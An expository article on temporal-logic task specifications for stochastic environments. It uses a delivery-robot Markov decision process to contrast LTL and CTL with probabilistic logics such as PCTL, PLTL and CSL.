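# Temporal-logic task specifications in stochastic environments: what standard logics leave out and what probabilistic logics add

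## Temporal logic, Markov models and a worked example

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open or that every request eventually gets an answer. Computer scientists took it up in the late 1970s to state what a program must do. Engineers have since used the same languages to give tasks to robots, vehicles and learning agents. A typical instruction is "reach the loading bay and don't hit anybody on the way". Formulas are useful because they specify details that the English leaves open, such as whether the robot must reach the bay once or every morning, and a computer can check them against a model of the system.

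The best-known temporal logics cannot express probability. A run of the system either satisfies a formula or doesn't. But wheels slip and doors stick, so an agent in the physical world can rarely satisfy a formula on every possible run. Its designer then needs to know the probability that a run satisfies the formula, which requires a logic to specify the task and a probabilistic model of the environment.

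### Facts, traces and LTL

The smallest unit of a temporal logic is the atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at a given moment and whose truth doesn't depend on any other proposition. The survey monograph *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives "traffic light is green" as an example. "Traffic light is either green or red" is not atomic, because it joins two simpler statements.

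This example uses a delivery robot in an office building and two atomic propositions: g, "the robot is at the goal", and c, "the robot has collided with something". The trace of a run is the sequence of sets of propositions that are true at each step. If the robot reaches the goal at the third step, stays there and never collides with anything, the trace is ∅, ∅, {g}, {g}, and so on forever. Traces are infinite by convention, which suits systems with no natural end, such as an operating system or a patrol. A task that does end also fits if its last state repeats forever.

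A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single infinite trace. In the usual grammar, given in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025), a formula is either an atomic proposition or a combination of smaller formulas using "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X and U. X φ is true at a step if φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from the current one until ψ is true. Two other common operators, F and G, are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ" and means that φ is true at the current step or some later one. G φ stands for ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true at the current step and every later one.

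| Operator | Reading | A task for the robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | always | never collide | G ¬c |
| F | eventually | reach the goal | F g |
| X | next | after a stop signal, stand still at the next step | G(stop → X still) |
| U | until | do not collide before reaching the goal | ¬c U g |

Operators nest, and much of the usefulness of LTL comes from that. Roy and colleagues use F(coffee ∧ F office) for an agent that must fetch coffee and then bring it to an office. G F p means that p happens infinitely often, which is how one writes a patrol, and F G p means that from some point on p stays true. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues have a robot that must keep returning to one region of its floor and must go to another whenever a PARK signal arrives, on condition that the signal is off infinitely often:

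G F ¬park → (G F region5 ∧ G(park → F region0))

The part before the arrow is an assumption about the world, not a requirement on the robot. If the assumption is false, the whole formula is true whatever the robot does, a feature of "if … then" that can surprise people.

The last formula in the table, ¬c U g, is the task in the worked example. The trace ∅, ∅, {g}, {g}, … satisfies it. The trace ∅, {c}, {c}, … does not, because the robot collides and never reaches the goal. The trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … also fails, even though it contains no collision, because "until" requires that g eventually hold. The formula imposes nothing after the robot first reaches the goal, so a robot that collides later has still completed the task. The formula G ¬c ∧ F g rules out those later collisions too.

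All this concerns one trace, but a system usually has many. By convention, a system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its runs do, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. The "all" is implicit in the formula.

### All runs and some run: CTL

CTL (computation tree logic) makes the quantifier "for all runs" explicit and adds a second, "for some run". In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla define CTL over a graph with a finite set of states, arrows for the possible moves (at least one out of every state), and the atomic propositions true in each state. Starting from one state and repeatedly following every arrow unfolds the graph into an infinite tree, in which each branch is a possible run.

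In CTL, a quantifier precedes every temporal operator, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". AF p means p is inevitable, and EF p means p is possible. AG p means p is true at every state of every run, and EG p means p is true throughout at least one run. For the robot, A(¬c U g) is true at the start if every run reaches the goal without a prior collision, and E(¬c U g) is true if at least one does.

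A CTL formula is true or false of a state, so path quantifiers can be nested. For example, AG EF start means that from every reachable state, some path leads back to the start. No LTL formula expresses this, but CTL has no equivalent of the LTL formula F G p, so neither logic contains the other. CTL formulas depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) keeps the nesting but replaces the quantifiers A and E with bounds on probability.

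It is understandable that standard temporal logics leave out probability, given what they were designed for. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) was concerned with operating systems and other concurrent programs that are not supposed to halt, and so cannot be judged by their final output. He used only the operators F and G; X and U were added later. He noted that his framework also covered programs that drive robots, but all his examples were ordinary programs. Vardi (2008), in a history of the field, points out that an earlier discussion of temporal logic had already mentioned processes that are "deterministic or stochastic", but Pnueli's paper did not address the stochastic ones.

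Clarke and Emerson introduced CTL in a 1981 workshop paper, *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, published in 1982. The paper also launched model checking, in which a program searches the graph of a finite-state system and reports whether a formula holds. Until then people had proved programs correct by hand, which the two found tedious, judging by a passage in Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking*. Queille and Sifakis independently developed much the same method in France. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues could check state machines with several hundred states in seconds, and by 1995, according to Vardi, several chip-design projects at Intel used model checking. Requiring a formula to hold on all runs is sensible for a circuit, because a designer who finds a single bad run can fix the bug behind it, but bad runs caused by a slippery floor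 can't be removed this way.

### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain has a set of states, an initial state, a probability of moving from each state to each other state (or of staying put), and the same labels as before to record which atomic propositions are true in each state. The probabilities out of any one state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there, which is what "Markov" refers to.

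A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The chain's transition function P(s, s′) becomes P(s, a, s′), the probability of moving to s′ when the agent takes action a in s.

The delivery robot makes a very small MDP. It has three states. At the start neither proposition is true, at the goal g is true, and in the collision state c is true. At the start the robot can attempt the short route or the long one, with these (invented) odds:

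| Action at the start | Reaches the goal | Stays at the start | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Long route | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

Once the robot reaches the goal or collides, it stays in that state forever, whatever it does. The task is ¬c U g. The stricter formula G ¬c ∧ F g is equivalent in this model because the robot never leaves the goal. The lecture *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic* (Katoen, 2011) gives an example of the same form, ¬illegal U goal, for a system that must reach its goal by legal moves.

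The model is crude in two ways. It counts each attempt as one step however long the corridor is, so it ignores the time an attempt takes. It also assumes that a failed attempt does not change the odds of the next one. A real robot that has failed five times in a row may well have a damaged wheel, which would make its sixth attempt less likely to succeed than its first. A modeller could account for this by adding a "wheel damaged" state. This is the standard remedy, because the state in a Markov model must include everything about the past that affects the future.

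A policy, a rule that picks the agent's action from what has happened so far, turns the MDP into a process with definite probabilities. The most general kind of policy takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each available action. "Always take the short route" is a very simple policy. Under it, the second row of the table no longer applies, leaving a Markov chain that moves from the start to the goal with probability 0.90, back to the start with probability 0.08, and to a collision with probability 0.02. "Always take the long route" gives a different chain on the same three states.

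A policy may also randomise. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each attempt, averaging the two rows gives the resulting chain's probabilities, which are 0.70 for the goal, 0.2895 for staying and 0.0105 for a collision. A policy may also use memory, as in "short route first, long route after any failure". Its chain needs four states instead of three, because the robot behaves differently "at the start, no attempt yet" and "at the start after a failure", and each needs its own state. A policy that remembers everything can need infinitely many states. Roy and colleagues note that this is not a problem for LTL tasks, since policies with finite memory suffice for them and produce finite chains.

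### Probabilities for infinite runs

Once a policy is fixed, the probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities. If the robot always takes the short route, the probability that it fails once and then crashes (start, start, collision) is 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016.

LTL formulas, however, are about infinite runs, and multiplication alone is not enough for these. In one such run, the robot stays at the start forever. The probability of n failed attempts in a row is 0.08 to the power n, which is 0.0064 for two attempts, about 0.0005 for three, and approaches zero as n grows. The probability of the infinite run is smaller than all of these numbers, so it must be 0, even though each step of the run is possible. In a chain that tosses a fair coin forever, every run has probability 0, so the probability of a set of runs cannot in general be found by adding up the probabilities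 of individual runs.

The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of runs. For example, 0.0016 is the probability of the set of all infinite runs that begin with start, start, collision. A set that contains every infinite continuation of one finite prefix is called a cylinder set. The usual rules of probability apply to these sets. If sets have no runs in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite list of sets. The probability of a set's complement, which contains all the runs outside the set, is 1 minus the probability of the set. A standard theorem of measure theory guarantees that the prefix probabilities extend in exactly one way to all the sets that can be built from cylinder sets by taking such unions and complements.

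The runs that satisfy a formula must also be shown to form such a set, and Katoen sketches the argument for "until". For any number n, the first n steps of a run determine whether it reaches the goal within n steps without colliding first. In a finite chain, the runs that do so are therefore a union of finitely many cylinder sets. Taking the union over all n gives all the runs that satisfy the formula. For the robot, the prefixes are (start, goal), (start, start, goal), (start, start, start, goal), and so on.

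Under each policy, the robot has a definite probability of satisfying ¬c U g. Threshold satisfaction requires this probability to be at least some number p chosen by the designer. There are two stricter standards. Sure satisfaction requires that no possible run violates the formula, while almost-sure satisfaction requires only that the violating runs have total probability 0. The two differ because the run that never leaves the start is possible and violates the formula, but has probability 0. Without a policy, the MDP has no definite probability of satisfying the formula, though one can ask for the highest or lowest probability that any policy achieves.

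### Three kinds of not knowing

Everyday speech has one word, uncertainty, for several situations that call for different mathematics. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues arrange their models in a sequence partly on this basis, from plain graphs to MDPs to models in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain. (They also treat agents that cannot see the state they are in, which is a problem about sensors and can come on top of any of the others.)

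In the delivery robot example, the only uncertainty is the outcome of each attempt. The probabilities in the table are exact by stipulation, and further study would not help anyone predict the next outcome. Markov chains and MDPs are designed for this kind of uncertainty, where outcomes are random but their probabilities are known.

The figure of 0.02 is itself an estimate, probably from a few hundred trials, and the true rate may be 0.01 or 0.04. A million more trials would nearly eliminate this uncertainty, but the robot would still crash at the same rate. Treating the estimate as exact does little harm for a single attempt but can mislead badly over many. Suppose the collision rate on the short route is either 0 or 0.04, and each is equally likely, so that the average is still 0.02. If 100 robots make one attempt each, the chance that none of them collides is about 51 per cent (a half,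 plus half of 0.96 to the power 100). With a known rate of 0.02, it would be about 13 per cent (0.98 to the power 100). The results differ because in the first case all the robots share one unknown rate, which makes their outcomes correlated. Even this calculation requires probabilities for the two candidate rates. Often these are unknown, and we can say only that the rate lies somewhere in a range.

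The remaining kind is a choice that someone else makes, such as whether a cleaner leaves a trolley in the short corridor. In Pnueli's programs, the open choice was which processor would take the next step, and he attached no probability to it. Such choices are called nondeterminism, a term that also covers the robot's own choice of route, although the designer makes that one. One could count trolleys for a month and use the count to estimate a probability, which is reasonable as long as the cleaner takes no notice of the robot. If he enjoys blocking the robot, however, his behaviour depends on what the robot does, and last month's count is no guide to tomorrow. The designer then has to find either a policy that does well enough against anything the cleaner might do, or evidence that he really does act at random with a fixed probability.

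## What standard temporal logic can and cannot say about a random system

The delivery robot's task is ¬c U g, to reach the goal without colliding first. Let x be the probability that a robot at the start completes the task if it always takes the short route. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90 and returns the robot to the start with probability 0.08, where its chance of success is x again. So x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The same reasoning for the long route gives 0.50/0.501, or about 0.998. About half the attempts on the long route fail, but nearly all of those failures return the robot to the start, where it can try again.

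### Standards of satisfaction

A designer can hold a policy to any of several standards. The table applies them to the task and to a second formula, F(g ∨ c), which means that the outing eventually ends in a delivery or a collision.

| Standard | Requirement on formula φ | F(g ∨ c) | ¬c U g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure satisfaction | every possible run satisfies φ | fails | fails |
| Almost-sure satisfaction | φ has probability 1 | holds | fails |
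| Threshold satisfaction | φ has probability at least p | holds for every p | short route: holds for p up to 0.978; long route: up to 0.998 |
| Positive probability | φ has probability above 0 | holds | holds |

F(g ∨ c) fails sure satisfaction only because of the run that never leaves the start. That run has probability 0, so the formula holds almost surely. The task itself doesn't hold almost surely on either route, because both have a positive probability of collision. Only a probability threshold distinguishes the routes. With p = 0.99, only the long route passes.

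A designer with no particular p in mind can ask for the maximal satisfaction probability, the highest probability of φ that any policy achieves. For the robot this is 0.998, which it achieves by taking the long route every time. Mixing the routes does not help. One short attempt followed by long ones succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.998, about 0.980, and tossing a fair coin before each attempt gives 0.985.

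Before anyone has fixed a policy, the designer must also state whether some policy or every policy has to meet the standard. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues) combines each of these two options with "on all runs", "with probability 1", "with positive probability" and "on some run", which makes eight quantifiers. "For some policy" suits choices that the designer controls, while "for every policy" suits choices made elsewhere, such as by an operating system's scheduler. At a threshold of 0.99, at least one of the robot's policies passes, but not all of them do.

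### Two routes with the same graph

The two routes give chains with the same states, labels and transitions. Only the transition probabilities differ, and LTL and CTL verdicts do not depend on them. Both routes fail the LTL specification, which must hold on every run, because a run can go straight from the start to a collision. In CTL, A(¬c U g) is false at the start of both chains, while E(¬c U g) and EF c are true. Any other CTL formula, however deeply nested its quantifiers, also has the same truth value for both routes, and this would remain so even if the long route's collision rate were one in a trillion.

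Almost-sure satisfaction is defined in terms of probability, but on finite chains it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Baier, Engelen and Roggenbach (1999) remark in *Establishing Qualitative Properties for Probabilistic Lossy Channel Systems* that whether an LTL formula has probability 1 on a finite chain depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) likewise note in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* that, for policies, only the set of outcomes with non-zero probability matters, not how likely each one is.

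### Constant risk and the word "always"

Now suppose the robot repeats the delivery forever, returning safely to the start after each one, and a collision still puts it out of service for good. The designer wants G ¬c, which means that a collision never happens. The probability of n deliveries without a collision is the probability of one delivery without a collision, raised to the power n.

| Deliveries | No collision, long route | No collision, short route |
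|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.803 |
| 100 | 0.819 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 3 in ten billion |
| without end | 0 | 0 |

A robot makes 500 deliveries on average before its first collision on the long route and 45 on the short route, yet G ¬c has probability 0 on both. The same is true under every policy, because each attempt carries a collision risk of at least 0.001. The probability of avoiding a collision for n attempts is therefore at most 0.999 to the power n, which tends to 0 as n grows. Since every policy attains the maximal satisfaction probability of 0, an instruction to maximise it does not exclude any policy.

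*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example of this effect. An agent in a good state has two actions, which keep it there with probabilities p₁ and p₂ at each step, and its task is to stay forever. If both probabilities are below 1, the agent succeeds with probability 0 whichever action it uses, so 0.999999 is no better than 0.5. If p₁ is exactly 1 and p₂ is 0.999999, only the first action is worth taking. An arbitrarily small change in p₁ can therefore move the best achievable probability of success from 1 to 0. Littman and colleagues call LTL "too unforgiving" for learning because no finite number of trials can distinguish 1 from slightly less than 1.

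If the collision risk never falls from one delivery to the next, the robot will eventually collide with probability one. If better maintenance cut the risk on the nth delivery to 1/(n+1)², the probability of never colliding would be one half. But a finite Markov chain cannot represent a risk that shrinks forever. In a finite chain, G ¬c has positive probability only if the robot can reach, without colliding, a collision-free set of states that it never leaves.

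### Where "all runs" and "probability 1" agree

The robot example shows that standard verdicts ignore the size of a probability. Their relation to statements that use only "probability 1" and "positive probability" is less obvious. To settle this, *PCTL Expressiveness* (Katoen, 2011) compares CTL with qualitative PCTL, a restricted version of PCTL whose only bounds are P=1 and P>0. Negating these bounds gives "probability below 1" and "probability 0".

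The two logics agree on some formulas. For example, "some run reaches a" (EF a) is equivalent to "a is reached with positive probability" (P>0(F a)). If the probability is positive, the set of runs that reach a can't be empty, so some run reaches a. Conversely, if some run reaches a, it does so after a finite prefix. The probability of that prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Every run that begins with the prefix also reaches a, so the probability of reaching a is at least that of the prefix.

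Applying the same result to "not a" and negating both sides shows that AG a is equivalent to P=1(G a). For a prohibition such as "never collide", sure and almost-sure satisfaction are therefore the same, because any possible collision happens at some finite step and so has positive probability. Relaxing the requirement from "on every run" to "with probability 1" does not make it easier to satisfy.

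For goals, holding with probability 1 differs from holding on every path, as it did for F(g ∨ c). Chatterjee and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the system moves from state s to a second state t with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays at s. At s, P=1(F t) is true but AF t is false.

### Random walks

The self-loop shows that AF is the wrong translation of "reaches with probability 1". Katoen proves that no other CTL formula is a correct translation either, if it has to cover chains with infinitely many states.

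The proof uses a random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From any number above 0, the walker steps away from 0 with probability p and towards it with probability 1 − p. Let x be the probability that a walker at 1 ever reaches 0. Either the first step goes to 0, or it goes to 2, and from there the walker has to get down to 1 and then down to 0. Each of these descents has probability x, because the walk looks the same from every number above 0. Therefore

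x = (1 − p) + p x²

The solutions are x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p. The smaller one is the probability of reaching 0, because the chance of reaching 0 within n steps is 0 when n = 0, grows with n and never exceeds the smaller solution. With p = 1/4 the solutions are 1 and 3, so the walker reaches 0 with probability 1. With p = 3/4 they are 1 and 1/3, so the probability is 1/3.

The two walks have the same states, labels and arrows, so every CTL formula has the same truth value at state 1 in both. "Reaches 0 with probability 1" is true at state 1 when p = 1/4 and false when p = 3/4, so no CTL formula is equivalent to it.

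On finite chains the result reverses. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives a CTL formula that does the job:

P=1(F a) ≡ A((EF a) W a)

W is "weak until", which is like U except that the right-hand side need never come true if the left-hand side holds forever. The formula is true when, on every run, *a* remains possible at each step until it happens. The proof uses the fact that, with probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it can't leave, and then visits every state in that group infinitely often. The run can miss *a* with positive probability only if it can enter a group that contains no *a* without passing through *a* first. Since *a* is unreachable from inside such a group, the CTL formula excludes runs that enter one before reaching *a*. For the robot, the formula with *g* in place of *a* is false on both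 routes, because a robot that has collided can't reach the goal. With "*g* or *c*" in place of *a*, it is true.

The outward-drifting walk satisfies the same CTL formula, since a path back to 0 exists from every number. But the chance of ever returning to 0 from state k is (1/3)^k, about one in 59,000 from state 10, and the walker drifts to higher and higher numbers. In a finite chain, the states that can reach *a* include one with the smallest chance of doing so. A run that stays among these states forever therefore gets infinitely many tries at reaching *a*, each with at least that chance of success.

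Translation also fails in the other direction, since no qualitative PCTL formula is equivalent to AF a. Katoen's argument compares two finite chains, each a line of states that takes n steps to reach a. In one of them, the first state also has a loop, so a run can stay there forever. AF a is therefore false at the start of that chain and true at the start of the other, although both reach a with probability 1. By induction, a qualitative formula with fewer than n nested probability operators has the same truth value at both starts. Since n can be arbitrarily large, every qualitative formula differs from AF a on some pair of chains. CTL and qualitative PCTL are thus incomparable. A designer who replaces "all" with "almost all" can no longer say that something is strictly inevitable.

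CTL cannot express the LTL formula F G a, but on a finite chain the nested formula P=1(F P=1(G a)) is true exactly when F G a has probability 1. This works because a run almost surely ends in a group of states that it never leaves, and F G a then requires a to be true in every state of the group.

### Fairness as a stand-in for probability

Planners often know which outcomes an action can have but not how likely each is. They still want to say that a robot that keeps trying to lift a block will eventually succeed. Fairness assumptions express this without probabilities by discarding some runs. Under strong fairness, a run counts only if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also visits each of that state's direct successors infinitely often. The run in which the robot stays at the start forever is unfair because it keeps returning to the start but never reaches the goal.

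On a finite chain, the probability of reaching a is 1 exactly when every fair run reaches a, and Katoen states the same for "until". CTL with fairness therefore agrees with qualitative PCTL, and F(g ∨ c) is true of the robot in both. The task ¬c U g is still false, because fairness removes the runs with probability 0 but not the runs that end in a collision, which are the ones a designer worries about.

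Aminof and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold for LTL goals in general. In planning, a strong solution reaches its target on every run, and a strong cyclic solution reaches it on every fair run. For plans with finite memory, reaching the target on every fair run is the same as reaching it with probability 1. Their counterexamples for other LTL goals use a system with a left, a middle and a right state. From the middle it can go left or right, and from either side it returns to the middle. The run left, middle, right, middle, repeated forever, is fair because it uses every transition infinitely often.

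The goal "be at the left, and again two steps later", F(left ∧ X X left), is met with probability 1 if the choice at the middle is random with fixed non-zero odds, but it is never met on the alternating run. Fairness constrains how often each outcome occurs but not the order, whereas a random process almost surely produces every finite pattern that keeps having a chance to occur. According to Aminof and colleagues, some researchers confused the two notions and published several planning algorithms for fair runs that were correct only for probability 1.

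### The argument that standard logics are inadequate

The complaint against standard temporal logic can now take a definite form.

1. In a physical environment actions sometimes fail, so under every policy some possible run violates the task.
2. Standard verdicts, over all runs or over some run, depend only on which transitions are possible.
3. "All runs" therefore rejects every policy, and "some run" accepts any policy with the slightest chance of success.
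4. The designer has to choose between policies that differ only in how likely they are to succeed.
5. So standard temporal logic is inadequate for stating tasks in such an environment.

Verdicts depend only on the possible transitions by definition, and the two routes show what follows from this. The claim that every policy has a bad run has exceptions, and it depends on the model. Some requirements hold on all runs because software enforces them, for example that the robot never opens its parcel drawer before somebody has entered a code. The modeller also partly decides which runs count as possible. A model of an office corridor leaves out meteorite strikes, for example, because they are too unlikely. Every designer drops some transitions for this reason, and so applies a probability threshold without stating it. But a collision rate of 0.001 per attempt is too high to leave out, so the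 claim still holds for tasks like the robot's.

The argument's conclusion is too broad, because it counts only against the convention that standard temporal logic uses to judge systems, and not against its language for describing runs. An LTL formula picks out a set of runs, and that set always has a definite probability under a given policy. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, credit this result to Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). A designer can therefore keep LTL unchanged and judge a system by the probability that its runs satisfy the formula. Baier and colleagues treat the probability of a formula in a state as its "truth value", a number between 0 and 1 in place of yes or no. Littman and colleagues say that an agent with an LTL task should maximise the probability of satisfying it, which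 for a single delivery means taking the long route.

Shao (2025) extends this reply in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, arguing that a learning agent already maximises some quantity and that the probability of satisfying an LTL formula is the natural choice. Shao therefore considers the explicit thresholds of probabilistic LTL "less useful" for learning and says they complicate proofs of optimality.

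The outside approach can also succeed where the usual alternative, a numerical reward, fails. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. The first of its two actions always passes through a bad state before reaching the goal. The second leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. Maximising the probability of ¬b U g correctly selects the second action for every p below 1, since the first never satisfies the task. A reward-based version gives the agent 1 at the goal, subtracts a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right choice. When p is 0.3, no penalty does, because raising it lowers the expected return of the second action faster than that of the first. The formula stays the same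 as p changes, but the penalty needs retuning, and no penalty works once p exceeds 0.2.

### The case for yes-or-no answers

The argument also assumes that designers need numbers, which much of the early work on random systems did without. Lehmann and Shelah's *Reasoning with time and chance* (1982) kept the formulas of linear-time logic and reinterpreted them for random systems, with 1 as the only probability that appears explicitly. It gives complete sets of axioms for systems in general, for finite systems and for systems with bounded transition probabilities. Hart and Sharir's *Probabilistic Propositional Temporal Logics* introduced branching-time logics that also do not refer to the actual transition probabilities. Work on automatic checking also used probability 1 as its standard. Pnueli and Zuck's *Probabilistic verification* (1993), for instance, gave a procedure that decides whether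 a finite-state program meets its specification with probability 1. For concurrent programs, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis require probability 1 under every scheduler.

These researchers were mostly concerned with randomised algorithms, where the programmer adds the randomness deliberately. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that qualitative questions are often better for such programs. If a scheduler picks threads at random, for example, every thread should make progress with probability 1. A threshold of 0.99 would have to be justified by studying how much failure the whole system can tolerate. Qualitative answers also usually take less computation, and they still hold if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

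The last advantage has a limit. Qualitative verdicts tolerate errors about how likely an event is, but they can change if we are wrong about whether it can happen at all. If the short route's collision rate is 0.04 instead of 0.02, every qualitative verdict on the robot stays the same, while its probability of success falls from 0.978 to about 0.957 (if the extra collisions replace successes). If the long route's rate is 0 instead of 0.001, and successes make up the difference, "reaches the goal with probability 1" changes from false to true, while the probability of success rises only from 0.998 to 1. A programmer knows which outcomes a coin toss can have, but a designer can't find out by testing whether a rare failure of wheels on a wet floor has probability zero.

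### What maximising leaves out

For a single task that ends, keeping LTL and maximising the probability of satisfying the formula resolves most of the complaint. For unending tasks, this method cannot rank policies when all of them have probability 0 of satisfying the formula, although a designer can often fix this within LTL. The formula ¬c U (g ∧ X(¬c U g)) describes two deliveries without a collision. Extending the pattern to 1,000 deliveries gives a formula with maximal probability 0.14, and the policy that achieves this takes the long route. However, the formula is unwieldy and the number of deliveries is arbitrary.

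Requirements of different importance are harder to handle. In the single delivery, the designer might accept a collision probability of at most 0.01 and, within that limit, want the robot to arrive at the first attempt as often as possible. Maximising the probability of X g selects the short route, whose collision probability of 0.022 is over the limit. Maximising the probability of ¬c U g selects the long route, which arrives at the first attempt only half the time. Joining the two formulas with "and" selects the short route again, because a late arrival and a collision then count equally as failures. The best policy takes the short route on the first attempt with probability 0.44 and the long route otherwise, and uses the long route for any later attempts. It arrives at the first attempt with probability 0.68 and collides with probability 0.01. To state this problem, the designer needs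 to bound the probability of one formula while maximising that of another.

A requirement may also concern the robot's chances partway through a run. "At every moment, the robot has at least a 0.9 chance of getting back to its charger" is a probabilistic relative of the CTL formula AG EF start. A trace is not enough to check this requirement, because it records where the robot went but not how likely the robot was to get back at each step. The designer has to put the 0.9 bound inside the formula, within the scope of "always".

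## Logics with probability thresholds: PCTL and probabilistic LTL

Hansson and Jonsson designed PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, for requirements with a probability bound inside the description of a run. Their example is a service that, after every request, has at least a 98 per cent chance of responding within two seconds. The requirement covers the whole run, but the 98 per cent bound applies separately at each request. A single bound on the whole run would instead require at least a 98 per cent chance that every request in the run gets a response within two seconds.

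PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a run. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, give this grammar:

- State formulas: Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p(φ)
- Path formulas: φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here a is an atomic proposition, ⋈ is a comparison such as ≥ or <, p is a fraction between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. A state satisfies P≥p(φ) if the runs that start there and satisfy φ have total probability at least p. Bounded until, Φ U≤k Ψ, is ordinary until with a deadline, so Ψ must become true within k steps. F≤k Ψ is short for true U≤k Ψ, and P≥p(G Φ) means that the robot reaches a state where Φ is false with probability at most 1 − p. If each step lasts one second, the requirement on the service becomes

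P≥1(G(request → P≥0.98(F≤2 served)))

PCTL's grammar allows only one temporal operator directly under each P. The patrol specification P≥0.9(G F p) is not a PCTL formula, because F p needs its own probability bound before G can apply to it.

### What nesting adds

Consider a requirement on a robot's battery:

P≥0.99(G(low → P≥0.95(F≤10 dock)))

A PCTL formula can require that, with probability at least 0.99, whenever the battery is low, the robot has a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching a dock within 10 steps. A program checks such a formula from the inside out. It first computes the probability of docking within 10 steps from each state and marks the states where this is at least 0.95. It then treats the mark as an atomic proposition and computes the probability that the robot is in a marked state whenever its battery is low.

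Suppose that a robot with a low battery finds a dock with probability 0.26 at each step, however long it has already searched. From every low-battery state, its chance of docking within 10 steps is 1 minus 0.74 to the power 10, or 0.951. The inner requirement therefore holds whenever the battery is low, so the outer probability is 1. Without the inner bound, the formula would be P≥0.99(G(low → F≤10 dock)), which is false because the robot has a 4.9 per cent chance of docking late each time the battery runs low. The chance of no late docking in 100 such episodes is about 0.006, and over an endless run it is 0. The nested formula avoids this problem because it allows any number of late dockings, as long as the robot's chance of docking on time meets the inner bound whenever the battery is low.

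The outer bound limits the probability that the robot ever reaches a state from which it is too unlikely to dock in time. If the chance of docking in time from the basement is only 0.5, the formula allows at most 1 per cent of runs ever to reach the basement with a low battery. If every outing carries the same small risk of this, it eventually happens with probability 1 and the formula is false, so the designer needs a time bound on the outer operator too, such as G≤1000.

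Nested formulas can also distinguish systems that no LTL formula can. For example, in one building, a robot always enters a corridor where it has a 2/3 chance of avoiding a collision. In another, it is equally likely to enter a clear corridor, where that chance is 1, or a crowded one, where it is 1/3. If the corridors carry the same labels, every trace, and therefore every LTL formula, has the same probability in both buildings. But P≥0.6(G P≥0.5(G ¬c)) is true only in the first building. There, the robot's chance of staying safe is at least 2/3 until a collision happens, so 2/3 of runs satisfy the part inside the outer bound. In the second building, the half of runs that enter the crowded corridor violate that part immediately, whether or not a collision follows.

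### Probabilistic LTL

Probabilistic LTL (PLTL) puts a single probability bound around an LTL formula, as in P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)]. The bound can't go inside the formula, but the formula may combine temporal operators freely, so a patrol task such as G F p is allowed. Roy and colleagues use a slightly larger version that can join several bounded formulas with "and" and "or".

The coffee errand shows how PLTL differs from PCTL. The nearest PCTL formula is P≥0.9(F(coffee ∧ P≥0.9(F office))). If the robot gets coffee with probability 0.9 and then reaches the office with probability 0.9, the PCTL formula is true, but the PLTL formula is false because the whole errand succeeds with probability only 0.81. Suppose instead that the robot always gets coffee, half the time from a machine where it is then certain to reach the office and half the time from one where its chance is 0.8. The PLTL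 formula is now true because the errand succeeds with probability 0.9, but the PCTL formula is false because only half the runs reach a coffee machine from which the chance of reaching the office is at least 0.9. PLTL is the better choice when only the outcome matters. The logic PCTL* contains both.

Both logics express deadlines in steps, while CSL (continuous stochastic logic) expresses them in real time. CSL applies to continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system stays in each state for a random length of time before it moves. For example, if a repair time is exponentially distributed with a mean of half an hour, the repair finishes within an hour with probability 1 − e⁻², about 0.865, so P≥0.8(F≤1 repaired) is true. CSL can also bound the long-run proportion of time that a system spends in given states.

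### The robot with and without a deadline

To check an unbounded "until" on a finite chain, a program first finds the states that can't reach the goal and sets their probability to 0. It then solves one linear equation per state, and Katoen notes that the solution is unique. Without the first step, the equation for the collision state would be x = x, which is true for every number. For the robot's start state, the solution is again 0.998 on the long route and 0.978 on the short one.

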